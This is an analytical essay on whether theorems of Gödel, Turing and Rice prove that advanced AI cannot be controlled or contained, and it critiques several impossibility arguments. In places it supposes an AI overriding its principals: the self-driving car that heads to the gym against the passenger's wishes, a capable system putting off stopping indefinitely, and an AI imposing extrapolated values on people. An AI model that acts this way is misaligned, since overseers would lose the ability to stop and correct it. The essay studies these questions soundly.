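# Can Advanced AI Be Controlled? Gödel, Unpredictability and the Limits of Oversight

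## What do the theorems of Gödel, Turing and Rice say, and what is control?

Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether people could control an artificial intelligence far more capable than themselves. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks they could not, at least not fully. *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020) concludes that people can hope for "Safer AI" but never for completely safe AI, and bases part of its case on theorems of logic and computability. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that engineers can design machines that are provably beneficial to people under stated assumptions. The theorems Yampolskiy uses date from 1931 to 1953 and concern arithmetic and computer programs in general. Their implications for AI depend on exactly what they state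 and on what a person means by "control".

Definitions of control vary considerably. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) uses a very general one, in which system A controls system B if A can influence B to bring about the states of the world that A wants. A narrower definition is enough for people and machines. In this sense, control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system and have their intervention take effect.

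This leaves open how reliable the ability has to be. Saying that people can control a system may mean only that commands and corrections work in most cases, which ordinary experience can support. A stronger claim is that the controls fail no more than, say, once in a million uses, with evidence for that figure. The strongest claim is a guarantee that the controls work in every case covered by stated assumptions. Testing can establish a guarantee only if it covers every one of those cases, so a guarantee normally requires a proof.

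The debate often conflates these claims. When Yampolskiy denies "full" control, he is denying that control can be guaranteed. He adds that anything less is insufficient where human extinction is at stake, but that is a judgement about acceptable risk and does not follow from any theorem of logic. Brcic and Yampolskiy likewise conclude from their survey of impossibility results that the deductive ones rule out 100% guarantees. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) allow that something weaker may be possible. In the best case, they write, people would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful.

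"Every case" is also ambiguous. It can mean every situation that one particular system might meet, or every system that anyone might build. The theorems are much more about the second than the first.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about formal systems. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. The theorems apply only if the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, and if a mechanical procedure can recognise its axioms. The system must also contain a little arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, seven axioms about counting, addition and multiplication are enough for the first theorem, and the standard proofs of the second need slightly more. Some interesting theories do not meet these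 conditions. The arithmetic of addition alone and elementary Euclidean geometry, for example, are both complete, and an algorithm can answer every question in either theory.

Let F be any system that meets the conditions. Gödel's first theorem is that some statement in the language of F is neither provable nor refutable in F. His second is that F cannot prove its own consistency.

The proof begins with a code. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turns facts about proofs into facts about numbers. "The number x encodes a proof of formula number y" becomes an arithmetical formula, a very long one, and from it one can build Prov(y), which is true when formula number y has a proof in F. A general construction known as the diagonal lemma then produces a sentence G for which F proves

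G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝),

where ⌜G⌝ is the code number of G. So G is true exactly if F does not prove it. Popular accounts have G announce its own unprovability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution with this way of talking, because the lemma delivers two sentences with the same truth value and no more than that.

Suppose F proves G. Then a proof of G exists, F can verify it, and so F proves Prov(⌜G⌝). But F also proves the equivalence, which together with G gives ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). That is a contradiction, so a consistent F does not prove G. Suppose instead that F proves ¬G. Then F proves that some number encodes a proof of G, while also proving of each particular number (0, 1, 2 and so on) that it does not. A consistent system can do this, so Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency to exclude it. J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by using a modified sentence.

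The second theorem follows from the first with little extra argument. F is strong enough to formalize the first half of this reasoning, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G. F does not prove G, so it does not prove its own consistency.

Calling G "unprovable" means only that F cannot prove it, not that nobody can. Adding G to F's axioms gives a new system that proves G in one line, though this system has a Gödel sentence of its own.

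### The halting problem

The corresponding result about computers concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops on an arbitrary input. Suppose someone has written a predictor, halts(p, x), that always finishes and is always right about whether program p stops on input x. We could then use it to write the following program.

```
q(p):
    if halts(p, p): loop forever
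    otherwise: stop
```

Program q takes the text of a program p, runs the predictor to check whether p would stop when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite of what is predicted. When q is run on its own text, it loops forever if the prediction is that it stops, and stops if the prediction is that it loops forever. The predictor is wrong about q either way, so no such predictor exists. Logicians call a yes-or-no question undecidable when, as here, no algorithm gives the right answer in every instance.

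This is a diagonal argument, a technique from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program text that might serve as input. Each cell holds "stops" or "runs forever". Program q does the opposite of each entry on the diagonal, so it differs from the first program in the first column, from the second program in the second column, and so on. This means q matches no row. But the table has a row for every program, so q can't be a program. The predictor was the only questionable part of q, so the predictor can't be a program either.

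Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found that Alan Turing's 1936 paper contains neither the halting problem nor the self-referential argument that textbooks usually credit to it. Turing's machines were meant to run forever. He proved that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol. That problem and the halting problem convert easily into each other. Stephen Kleene gave that argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

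In *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) distinguished his result from Gödel's. Gödel had found particular statements that a system can neither prove nor disprove, whereas Turing showed that no general method can sort the provable formulas of logic from the unprovable ones. Still, the halting problem gives a quick route to incompleteness. If a formal system that proves only truths about programs settled every question of the form "does p stop on x?", a program could solve the halting problem by listing the system's proofs until one answered the question. No program can do this, so the system must leave some of these questions open. If the system includes basic arithmetic, then whenever it leaves such a question open, the program in fact runs forever, because a program that stops leaves a finite record of its run, which the system can turn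 into a proof.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice showed that undecidability extends well beyond halting. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953), he proved that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

The usual modern proof turns a decider for any such property into a solution of the halting problem. It starts with a program b that has the property and assumes that a program which runs forever and outputs nothing lacks it. (If the program that runs forever has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.) To find out whether program a stops on input i, we write a new program t that first runs a on i, throws away the result, and then behaves exactly like b. If a stops, t computes what b computes and so has the property.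 If a never stops, t runs forever without output and so lacks it. Applying the decider to the text of t would therefore reveal whether a stops on i, without anyone having to run t.

Rice's theorem applies only to "what programs compute", meaning properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs share all of these properties, however different their texts. The theorem does not cover how a program is written. A simple scan can determine whether a program has fewer than a thousand lines, or whether it contains an instruction that opens a network connection. The text can also settle some questions about behaviour. For example, a program with no means of opening a connection, directly or through other software, opens none. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the scan does not identify exactly the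 programs that open a connection. It also flags programs that contain the instruction but never reach it.

Rice proved that the same result holds even for programs that always finish, because there are still infinitely many inputs to check. But the result doesn't rule out every method, as the paper notes: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

### All programs and one program

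Most replies to the impossibility arguments turn on that remark. Compare two claims. One is that for every method there is some program on which it fails. The other is that there is some program on which every method fails. Turing and Rice established the first. The second does not follow, and for halting it is false. Any single program, run on a given input, either stops or doesn't. Consider the two silly algorithms that ignore their input and always answer "yes" or always answer "no". One of them is right about that program. The difficulty is in knowing which, and for plenty of programs there is no difficulty at all:

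```
read a whole number n
print n + 1
stop
```

This program prints one number and ends. The halting theorem gives no reason to doubt it. Yampolskiy accepts the point for simple AI, and gives the example of a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe, which engineers can verify from its source code. Now take a program of the same length:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
```

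It stops only if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists, and the conjecture was still open at the start of December 2026. If an action is placed after the loop, the program will perform it only if the conjecture is false. So it can be hard to determine what even a very short program will do. No one has shown that this question is impossible to answer, though, and people and machines keep working on it. In September 2026 the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of the conjecture, as reported in 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). In this version the two numbers in the sum need not be prime, as long as each has an odd number of prime factors.

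A problem with no general solution can still be solved in many individual cases. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) establishes, for every Turing machine with five states and two symbols, whether it stops when started on a blank tape. Turing machines are the simple abstract computers on which the theory rests, and the number of states measures the size of the program. There are more than 16 trillion machines of this size, which an economical way of listing reduces to 181,385,789. Specialised programs dealt with all but 13 of these, which needed proofs of their own. One of the 13 falls into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The proof assistant Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, confirmed the result. The fifth Busy Beaver value is the number of steps taken by the longest-running of these machines that stops.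 In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this value, but the paper proves that it is 47,176,870.

This is a problem for the "positive error rate" of Alfonseca and colleagues. Undecidability implies that any checker that always gives an answer is wrong about infinitely many programs, since a finite number of mistakes could be fixed with a list of exceptions. But an error rate depends on how often those programs appear among the ones people actually check. The halting theorem does not determine that frequency, and for the five-state machines the number of errors is zero.

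Blanchard and colleagues also describe larger machines whose behaviour encodes famous problems. One with 25 states stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Another, with 744 states, stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, which was an open question when they wrote. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, recounts that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and that the communities around the proof language Lean verified the proof. The 744-state machine therefore runs forever, but the halting problem remains undecidable.

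A machine with only four more states is a harder case. It searches for a contradiction in ZF, the set theory that serves as the standard foundation of mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but by Gödel's second theorem ZF cannot prove that it never stops. A given formal system can therefore be unable to settle whether one particular program halts. A stronger system can still settle it, but only by using axioms that a sceptic may not accept.

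A proposed AI system is a particular program, or collection of programs, running on particular hardware. The general theorems don't rule out a proof that it is safe, but they don't show that such a proof is feasible either. A large system might be much more like the Goldbach program than the one that adds 1.

### What a checker has to give up

Suppose an engineer wants a tool that inspects programs and approves the safe ones, where "safe" means that the program never outputs some forbidden command. The tool should be sound (it never approves an unsafe program), complete (it approves every safe one), and guaranteed to finish. By Rice's theorem, no tool can meet all three requirements for arbitrary programs, because it would then decide a non-trivial property of what programs compute.

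If the tool is allowed to run forever on some programs, it can be both sound and complete for certain properties. For "eventually stops", it can run the program and approve it when it stops, which approves every program that stops and no others. This method fails for "never outputs the forbidden command". Running a program for long enough will reveal the command if it is coming, but no amount of running can show that it will never come. According to a corollary in Rice, if a non-trivial property of outputs belongs to the program that outputs nothing, then no procedure can list all and only the programs that have the property, even with unlimited time. Safety in this sense is such a property, since a program with no output never outputs anything forbidden. For properties like this one, no tool can be both sound and complete, even if it is allowed to run forever.

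So engineers give up either soundness or completeness. Testing gives up soundness, because a tester who tries a thousand inputs and sees no fault will pass a program even if it fails on the next one. Compilers that check types, and most tools for proving programs correct, give up completeness. They reject some correct programs or return no verdict on them. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes tools of this sort for the halting problem, which answer HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN.

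The method behind most of the five-state results shows how a sound but incomplete tool can work. Tracking exactly which configurations a machine will pass through may be hopeless, so the tool looks for a larger but simpler set that includes the starting configuration. It then checks that no step leads out of the set and that the set contains no halting configuration. If both checks succeed, the machine is guaranteed to run forever. If either check fails, the result is inconclusive, because the configuration that failed it may be one the machine never reaches.

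An incomplete tool can be sound and still useless if it rejects everything, and one that rejects nearly every useful program isn't much better. Turing's and Rice's theorems concern a tool that must handle any program it receives, including one built to defeat it. But an engineer whose program fails the check can rewrite it in a simpler form and submit it again, a possibility the theorems don't cover.

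### Checking a proof and finding one

An algorithm can check a finished proof by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. Since the proof is finite, the algorithm finishes. None of the theorems contradicts this, and Gödel's proof depends on it, because the formula for "x encodes a proof of y" has to describe something a machine can check.

The search for a proof has no such limit. Turing described a machine that produces every provable formula of logic, one after another. If a formula has a proof, the machine will eventually reach it; otherwise the machine runs forever without doing so, and no general method can tell you in advance which will happen. Turing noted that if Gödel had instead shown that either each formula or its negation is provable, we could answer every question by running this machine until the formula or its negation appeared.

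The Riemann hypothesis shows how much longer it can take to find a proof than to check one. The search lasted from 1859 to 2026. The resulting proof is about 17 million lines of code, and according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), two organisations that support Lean endorsed it the day after its release. Checking the proof does not require trusting whoever or whatever found it.

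A proof that a system is safe shows only that it meets its specification, the precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and a proof checker can't detect a mistake in that specification. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made such a mistake on purpose, with a Lean statement that looks like Goldbach's conjecture. For whole numbers in Lean, subtraction never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 comes out as 0. As a result, a condition that seems to require two primes to add up to the target is met whenever their sum is no larger than the target, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even number from 6 upwards. All six proof checkers in the test correctly accepted the proof, since the statement as written is true. When Karazoupis checked 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, 3 and 3 added up to the target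 only for the number 6.

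## Do paradoxical orders or unprovable truths rule out control?

Two arguments that people cannot fully control advanced AI draw directly on Gödel. Yampolskiy constructs an order that refers to itself, as a sentence in Gödel's proof does. Hector Zenil, a computer scientist at King's College London, and several co-authors argue from Gödel's theorem itself that a sufficiently general AI will encounter truths it cannot prove, so nobody can fully predict or constrain it.

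### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy gathers several dozen published definitions of the AI control problem and condenses them into the question of how people can stay safe and in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to their own. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence (a system that outperforms the best humans in practically every field) that keeps improving itself, because a solution there would cover easier cases too. Proving that nobody can control the hardest case, however, would not rule out controlling easier ones, most of which he leaves to future work.

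He sets out to prove impossibility from stated axioms, which is a higher standard than "I can't see any way to do that". He takes the distinction between these two senses of "impossible" from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

His main example is a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" What the car does depends on the type of control.

| Type of control | What the car does |
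|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder |
| Aligned | Pulls in at the next rest stop, on the guess that the passenger needs a toilet |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and drives to the gym, on the view that the passenger would benefit from a workout |

Yampolskiy also considers merging people with machines, but rejects the idea because the human brain would become the slow part of the combination and eventually drop out. He claims that none of the four types in the table can provide both control and safety with complete certainty. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), keeps the conclusion that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled".

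### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control by imagining a machine that is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. He concludes that the machine is uncontrolled either way. He compares the order to Gödel's proof and to the liar paradox, "This sentence is false".

He is right that no behaviour satisfies the order "Disobey!", read as "disobey this very order", but this is a fault in the order, not a failure of the machine. An order normally divides the things a machine might do into those that comply and those that don't, as "Stop the car" does. "Disobey!" would need a division in which a behaviour complies exactly when it does not comply, and no such division exists. The same is true if someone gives the order to a soldier, a dog or a voice-operated lamp. None of them has escaped anyone's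 control, because the order doesn't specify anything for them to do.

Yampolskiy's own contrast case supports the same conclusion. He distinguishes "Disobey!" from an order such as "draw a four-sided triangle", which a machine merely cannot fulfil. Unlike "Disobey!", the triangle order does separate compliant from non-compliant behaviour, although every possible behaviour turns out to be non-compliant. Still, nobody would say that a drawing program is out of control because it can't draw a four-sided triangle. It is hard to see why an order with even less content should support a stronger conclusion.

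The comparison with Gödel is also weaker than it looks, because "Disobey!" is like the liar sentence, not a Gödel sentence. A Gödel sentence G is a meaningful statement of arithmetic that can be true and unprovable in a formal system F without contradiction, because truth and provability are different properties. The liar sentence involves only truth, just as "Disobey!" involves only obedience. Alfred Tarski proved that a formal system of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences, so nobody can write the liar sentence in it.

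An order closer to Gödel's sentence would be "Do something that F cannot prove to be obedient." A behaviour complies with this order exactly when F does not prove that it complies. By the same reasoning as for G, if F is consistent, it cannot prove that any behaviour complies. The machine therefore obeys the order no matter what it does, and the only limit is on checking its obedience with a proof in F.

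A designer could make the car reject "Disobey!" as meaningless and ask what the passenger wants, or accept only "stop", "go" and the name of a destination, so that nobody could give it the paradox. Yampolskiy suggests "disobey my orders" as a longer version, but if this means the passenger's other orders, it makes sense and only conflicts with them. A rule that the latest order takes priority would settle the conflict. The car remains under control as long as it still brakes when someone says "stop". A badly made machine might do something dangerous when it receives a contradictory order, but that would be a defect to find and repair.

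Yampolskiy later described the result much more modestly. His survey with Brcic, published a year after the original argument, lists it as proved without full rigour and "under degenerate conditions". Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the proof covers only explicit control, leaving the status of the other three types open, and that it applies equally to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human being, and even to self-control. If the argument worked, nobody could control their own actions, since anyone can tell themselves to disobey. Brcic and Yampolskiy call this counter-intuitive and ask for a better definition of explicit control. A simpler response is that being able to carry out orders does not require being able to carry out nonsensical ones.

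### Obeying people and keeping them safe

The argument against delegated control has more substance. Yampolskiy objects to Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should implement "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more the people we wished to be. He expects that present humanity would find the wishes of this improved humanity unacceptable, so the AI would have to impose them on living people or change the people until they agreed. He thinks it likely that the improved humanity would come to value something fatal, such as antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. He gives only thin support for that likelihood, citing a thought experiment by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger in which a benevolent superintelligence concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future conscious beings.

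Much of Yampolskiy's argument depends on a claim he takes to be true by definition, that a superintelligent adviser must have values that differ from ours because otherwise it would not be very useful. But an adviser with the same values and better information would be useful, just as a navigator who shares the passengers' destination is useful for knowing the way. The worry about differing values still applies to proposals that extrapolate people's values as well as their knowledge, such as Yudkowsky's. How far such an extrapolation would depart from what people now want is an open question.

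The gym example also leaves out what happens if the passenger objects. If the passenger says "No, take me home" and the car turns round, the passenger has delegated a routine decision but kept the power to reverse it. If the car drives on to the gym, the passenger has lost control. Delegation alone doesn't determine which of these happens.

Yampolskiy dismisses implicit and aligned control in one sentence, saying that these intermediate points each trade some control for some safety without guaranteeing either. He concludes that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both". When von Wendt and Ellen summarised the argument on the forum LessWrong, a commenter replied that it relied on "grossly non-central semantics" and didn't support the claim that no intermediate arrangement could work. Another reader, Linda Linsefors, thought that the summary had picked out some of the paper's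 weakest parts and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields. Both readers' criticisms seem fair. The paper gives an argument against each extreme, one of them a paradox, but almost none against the range in between, where any sensible design would lie.

The supposed trade-off between control and safety also conflicts with Yampolskiy's graph, in which a system's autonomy rises with its capability while human control falls. He equates greater autonomy with less safety, so control and safety fall together. People can instead keep more control by accepting a less capable system, and he allows that the result "can still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

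Even so, obedience can conflict with safety, and showing this doesn't require Gödel's theorem. A machine cannot both carry out every order and never do harm if someone can order it to do harm. The car on the highway is a milder case. If it always stops immediately when told, it will sometimes stop in front of a lorry. Letting it choose when to stop means relying on its judgement, which could be mistaken, and a more capable system with aims of its own could use the same permission to put off stopping indefinitely. Designers have to decide which orders a machine may refuse or delay, and any decision gives up some obedience or some safety.

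Whose orders an AI should follow is a separate problem. Yampolskiy argues that if malicious people cannot control an AI, the rest of us cannot either, and that if they can, it is unsafe. Car keys are a partial answer, since they give control to the owner and withhold it from a thief, but keys can be stolen and an owner can be malicious. He also quotes Dustin Juliano's argument that someone could take an AI with a proof of safety, remove the parts that make it safe, and distribute the altered version so widely that nobody could recall it. This is a serious objection to the hope that one safe design would protect the world, but it does not refute the proof about the original design.

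### From an unprovable truth to an unsafe act

The second argument from Gödel rests on unprovable truths. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) argues that an artificial general intelligence must be computationally universal, meaning that it can in principle carry out any computation. If such a system operates within a formal framework, then by Gödel's theorem some propositions are true but unprovable in that framework. The paper argues that the system will meet such propositions as it explores problems, and will have to fall back on heuristics or outside data, "which may lead to unpredictable outcomes". Anyone who tries to constrain the system from outside will use a larger framework, which is also incomplete. The paper concludes that no finite hierarchy of controls can guarantee predictability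 or alignment, that is, behaviour in line with human values. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* says more plainly that a sufficiently powerful system will inevitably explore behaviours that nobody predicted or planned for.

It is hard to infer "M will do something unsafe" from "F leaves some truth unproved". One reason is that it isn't clear what "operating within F" means, since a language model does not derive its answers from axioms. A formal system can describe the model's computation, but then each particular thing the model does is provable, because the record of a finite computation can serve as a proof. Only general statements, such as "this program never issues the forbidden command", might be unprovable.

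Gödel's theorem guarantees that some statement can be neither proved nor disproved in F, but that statement need not be one an engineer cares about. A program that prints n + 1 and stops is provably harmless in F, even though F's own consistency can't be proved in F. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues contrast M, which can reason about all of arithmetic, with systems confined to the arithmetic of addition alone, which are predictable but too weak for general intelligence. M's wider reasoning doesn't matter very much, however, because what a system can reason about doesn't determine what it can do. For example, a computer that can run any program still can't send an email if its only output is a lamp.

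Suppose, however, that the undecided statement does concern safety, and says that a certain program never issues the forbidden command, whatever input it receives. If this is false, some finite run produces the command, and F can refute the claim from the record of that run, just as it can prove that a program stops. So if F can neither prove nor refute a claim of this form, the program is safe. This is little comfort to an inspector, who may have no way to know that a refutation will never turn up. But it is nearly the opposite of what the argument against control requires, because incompleteness leaves some safe programs without a proof of safety in F but doesn't make any program unsafe. Real-world harm is much harder to define than a forbidden command, but Gödel's theorem has no bearing on that problem of specification.

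The step from F to F′ also has a gap. Every stronger system leaves some statement undecided, but not necessarily the same one. A safety claim that F leaves undecided may have a short proof in F′, for anyone who accepts the extra axioms.

People also rely on heuristics when they can't settle a question, and the danger depends on what they are free to do in the meantime. A designer could require a machine to take no irreversible action until it has a proof that the action is permitted. Such a machine might do too little to be useful, but failing to find a proof would not by itself make it dangerous.

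The journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), makes a second argument in its *Supplementary Information*. It describes an AI agent that simulates an arbitrary program and whose outputs settle down only if the program stops. Anyone who could always tell whether such agents settle down could solve the halting problem. This is correct, but the paper then extends the result to "any LLM AI agent", or any agent built on a large language model. That does not follow, just as the halting theorem does not make every individual program unpredictable.

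*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) offers a more careful version of the Gödel step. It presents a choice between two kinds of logic for reasoning about an AI. First-order logic, which quantifies only over individual objects such as numbers, has a complete set of proof rules. Second-order logic, which also quantifies over sets and relations, has no such complete set. The paper correctly observes that no first-order theory can single out the natural numbers, because any theory true of them is also true of structures with extra, "non-standard" elements. But it wrongly concludes from this that first-order logic is too weak to contain Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers.

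That is wrong, because Peano arithmetic is ordinarily formulated as a first-order theory and is the textbook example of a theory to which Gödel's theorems apply. First-order logic is complete in the sense that its rules derive everything that follows from given axioms, whereas a theory is complete if its axioms settle every statement in its language. The rules can therefore be complete even though the axioms of Peano arithmetic leave some statements unsettled. The non-standard structures help to explain this incompleteness, since a Gödel sentence is true of the ordinary numbers but false in some of these structures.

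The conclusion about incompleteness does not depend on the mistaken claim. Gumbau Mezquita needs only a consistent, mechanically specified formal system F that contains Peano arithmetic, and infers that some AI systems are safe although F cannot prove it. This is right at least for safety properties such as never issuing a forbidden command. If F proved every true claim of safety, a program could list all the safe systems by listing F's proofs, and Rice's results rule that out. But this result concerns the class of all systems. It does not show that any particular AI is one of those whose safety F cannot prove, still less that it is dangerous. Gumbau Mezquita accepts, when discussing systems that modify themselves, that the lack of a general safety certificate does not imply that they are unsafe.

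### Many imperfect systems instead of one controlled one

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think misalignment is inevitable, so they propose managing it. Instead of one controlled AI, they would have many with different goals, and people would side with whichever were closest to human interests. They call this agentic neurodivergence. The idea doesn't depend on the Gödel argument, so it could be a good one even if that argument fails.

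Their theoretical argument is that if the systems have "orthogonal objectives", the chance that all of them become harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. If five systems each have an independent 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. But the chance that at least one does is about 41%, and it rises with every system added. The proposal therefore depends on the other systems being able and willing to restrain the harmful one, which the calculation does not address. Different goals also do not make failures independent. The 2025 version suggests that similarities among the commercial models may come from shared biases in their training data.

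In the experiments, language models debated ten ethical topics, including euthanasia, free speech and the exploitation of the Earth's resources. Each debate took place in two settings. In one, commercial models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok debated with a human expert assigned to provoke them. In the other, openly available models debated each other, and two of them, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, were instructed to be aggressive or to push extreme solutions. The researchers scheduled these disruptions at 30%, 50% and 70% of the way through. A debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or a run of repetitive turns, and the debates produced 1,029 comments in total.

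To detect changes of opinion, the researchers scored each comment for how far it departed from what came before. Meaning counted for 40% of the score, and emotional tone and text complexity for 30% each. They treated a sharp drop in stability as a change of opinion and attributed it to a provocateur whose recent comments were close enough in timing or content.

The commercial models rarely changed their opinions, while the open models often did, mostly under the influence of the two provocateurs. Comments from the commercial group fell into at most five clusters of meaning, and those from the open group into more than twelve. Explicit agreements outnumbered disagreements by 123 in the commercial group and by 90 in the open group. Total sentiment scores were 139.72 for the commercial group and 486.62 for the open group, but totals grow with the number of comments, so they do not show which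 group was more positive.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues read the results as evidence that open models form a more diverse and resilient ecosystem. But the comparison is flawed because one group faced a single human provocateur and the other faced two artificial ones. The researchers partly acknowledge this, saying that the difference likely explains the open models' greater variability. The grouping is also odd because LLaMA counts as proprietary although Meta lets people download it, and the human swayed LLaMA more than any other model in that group. The only human check on the automatic scores was the researchers' own review of a subset of the debates.

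More importantly, the debates measured variety of opinion. They did not test whether a group of AI systems could stop one member from doing harm, or any consequence of Gödel's theorem. If anything, the results count against the assumption that the models are independent, because two provocateurs moved most of the other open models. Failures would spread in an ecosystem where a couple of hostile members can sway the rest, yet the journal version treats this influence as a source of resilience.

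### Do human overseers escape the limits?

The journal version also warns that a central program to coordinate the agents would be another agent, and no easier to control. A human overseer might seem different. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows minds to be more than machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books from 1989 onwards. If a machine's mathematical abilities correspond to a formal system F, the argument goes, then F cannot prove its Gödel sentence G, but a human mathematician can see that G is true. So the mathematician can do something the machine can't, and the same applies to every other machine. If this were right, human overseers might recognise that some systems are safe even though no automatic checker could certify them.

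The standard rebuttal, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F proves that conditional too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. For simple systems there are good grounds to believe this, but a machine given the consistency of F as an additional axiom will prove G just as easily. Nobody has such grounds for a system complicated enough to match everything a human mathematician would ever assert. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on a set of axioms before Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction.

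This removes the reason for thinking that people can do what checkers can't, though it doesn't prove that the mind is a machine. No one has worked out whether the short program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture will ever stop. Most mathematicians are confident that the program searching for a contradiction in ZF set theory will run forever. They are confident largely because no contradiction has appeared in about a century of work, and a machine could weigh that evidence too.

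## Can any program decide whether an AI will do harm?

A third argument for impossibility, which drew a lot of press attention in 2021, starts from the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues set out to show that no program can always tell whether a superintelligence is about to harm people, and that therefore nobody can contain one completely. Their proof is the same in the 2016 preprint and the journal version, and is short enough to give in full.

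### The proof

In this model, a superintelligent machine is a computer with a program R. It takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. Containing it requires two functions.

```
Harm(R, D):
    if running R on D harms humans: answer TRUE
    otherwise: answer FALSE

Control(R, D):
    if Harm(R, D): block the run
    otherwise: allow it
```

Control is easy to write for anyone who already has Harm, so the question is whether Harm can exist. Suppose it does, and that it always finishes and is always right. Now take any Turing machine T and any input I, and write this program:

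```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans(), the last line of HaltHarm, is an instruction that harms people and takes a finite time. Running T on I harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world, so any harm has to come from HarmHumans(). HaltHarm reaches that line if and only if T stops on I. Harm would therefore return TRUE for HaltHarm with the input (T, I) exactly when T stops on I. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so Harm cannot exist.

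The proof is correct and is the usual proof of Rice's theorem, with "harms humans" as the property. Alfonseca and colleagues also say that Harm would have to simulate R in isolation so that the check itself harms no one. The proof doesn't need this claim, which isn't true in general. If neither R nor anything R can call contains HarmHumans(), a checker can answer FALSE without running R.

### From any program to a superintelligence

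The proof does not refer to intelligence. Even Yampolskiy, who wants the conclusion, notes that the result holds "only for arbitrary programs". To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence can simulate a universal Turing machine (a single machine that runs any program it receives as input), that the state of the world includes every input such a machine could take, and that R's language contains HarmHumans(). They conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem.

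The assumption is too weak to support the conclusion. To carry the halting problem over to one particular R, we would need a procedure that turns each T and I into a state of the world D, such that R harms people on D exactly when T stops on I. The ability to simulate T meets only part of this requirement, because R must also harm people when the simulation ends.

Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and eraser is in effect a universal machine. Suppose we give such a man a program and ask him to work through it by hand, then set fire to the house next door if it ever halts. He can work through the program, but whether he would set the fire depends on his character, which computability theory doesn't address. If he would, he is dangerous, and we can know this without predicting whether any program halts.

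The 2021 version follows the proof with a paragraph on approximate solutions, which contains the phrase "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate." This is a much milder claim than the paper's title, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. It also doesn't distinguish between allowing harmful runs and blocking harmless ones. A sound version of Control blocks every run it can't show to be harmless, so it errs only by blocking harmless runs, and undecidability doesn't guarantee that it will miss a catastrophe.

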